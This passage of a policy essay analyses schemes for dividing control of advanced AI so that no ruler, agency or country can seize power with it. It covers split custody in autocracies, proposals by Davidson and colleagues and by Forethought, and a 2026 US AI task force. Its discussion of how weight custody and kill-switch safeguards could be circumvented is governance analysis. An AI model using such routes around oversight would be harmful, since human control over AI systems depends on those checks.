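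This check works only if the ruler cannot quickly replace an official who refuses. In most autocracies he can, and Xi Jinping has removed men far more powerful than a permit officer. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they think some are harder to remove, such as contract terms that the technology enforces and oversight by other branches of government. An autocracy usually has no other branch that could insist on keeping such safeguards.

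Divided custody might harm everyone else by making an autocrat more secure. Fear of what a general or a police chief might do with AI is one of the few reasons for a ruler to automate his forces slowly. If the scheme removed that fear, he could put AI into surveillance and policing sooner. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a sufficiently advanced state might then predict and suppress unrest before it put pressure on the government. Permits that stop the army from using the model without the ruler's consent would not protect protesters from uses he approves.

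The scheme could also provoke the seizure it is meant to prevent. New security forces carried that risk in De Bruin's data, and an army that had to ask the secret police for its AI might be just as resentful. Uncertainty about copies adds to the risk, because a ministry that suspected the security service of secretly running the model could not check and might make its own copy. As the technology stands in 2026, the scheme seems more likely to go wrong because one agency secretly copies the model. If confidential computing becomes reliable enough to prevent copying, the greater danger will be that the scheme works and makes the ruler harder to remove.

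### Shared control in democracies

Proposals for democracies are also meant to restrain the head of government. Davidson and colleagues recommend that contracts between governments and AI companies let either side veto especially dangerous projects. They say armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend sharing information about the most powerful systems with legislators from all the major parties. They advise against concentrating development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, because having rival companies also divides control of AI.

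Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would divide control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) among countries. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the model's encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. These measures are meant to guard against the United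 States taking full control after the project succeeded.

On those terms, six founders could unlock the weights without American consent, while the United States would need five others. But once the founders had unlocked the model to run it in an American data centre, the weights would be in the memory of the machines there, and American troops could reach the switches first. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as the four-agency scheme, with the United States in the place of the ministry. It would give partners a say in only a few decisions, which Forethought expects to keep bureaucracy from slowing it down. Forethought calls the note work in progress and says that many of its details are probably wrong.

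In October 2026 the American government chose to coordinate AI under an intelligence official. President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. The force will report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

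The force looks like the security-service model but has much less power than a custodian. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and other groups, and it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not be a research laboratory. The announcement gives Clayton no authority to store model weights, run data centres or approve tasks, so the companies keep their models.

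The choice of an intelligence chief as leader still differs from Congress's decision in 1946 to put a civilian commission in charge of the atomic bomb. The new force has members from four parts of the government, but they all answer to the president. The president's authority over them and the choice of leader would matter much more if Washington later required companies to keep their model weights in government facilities.
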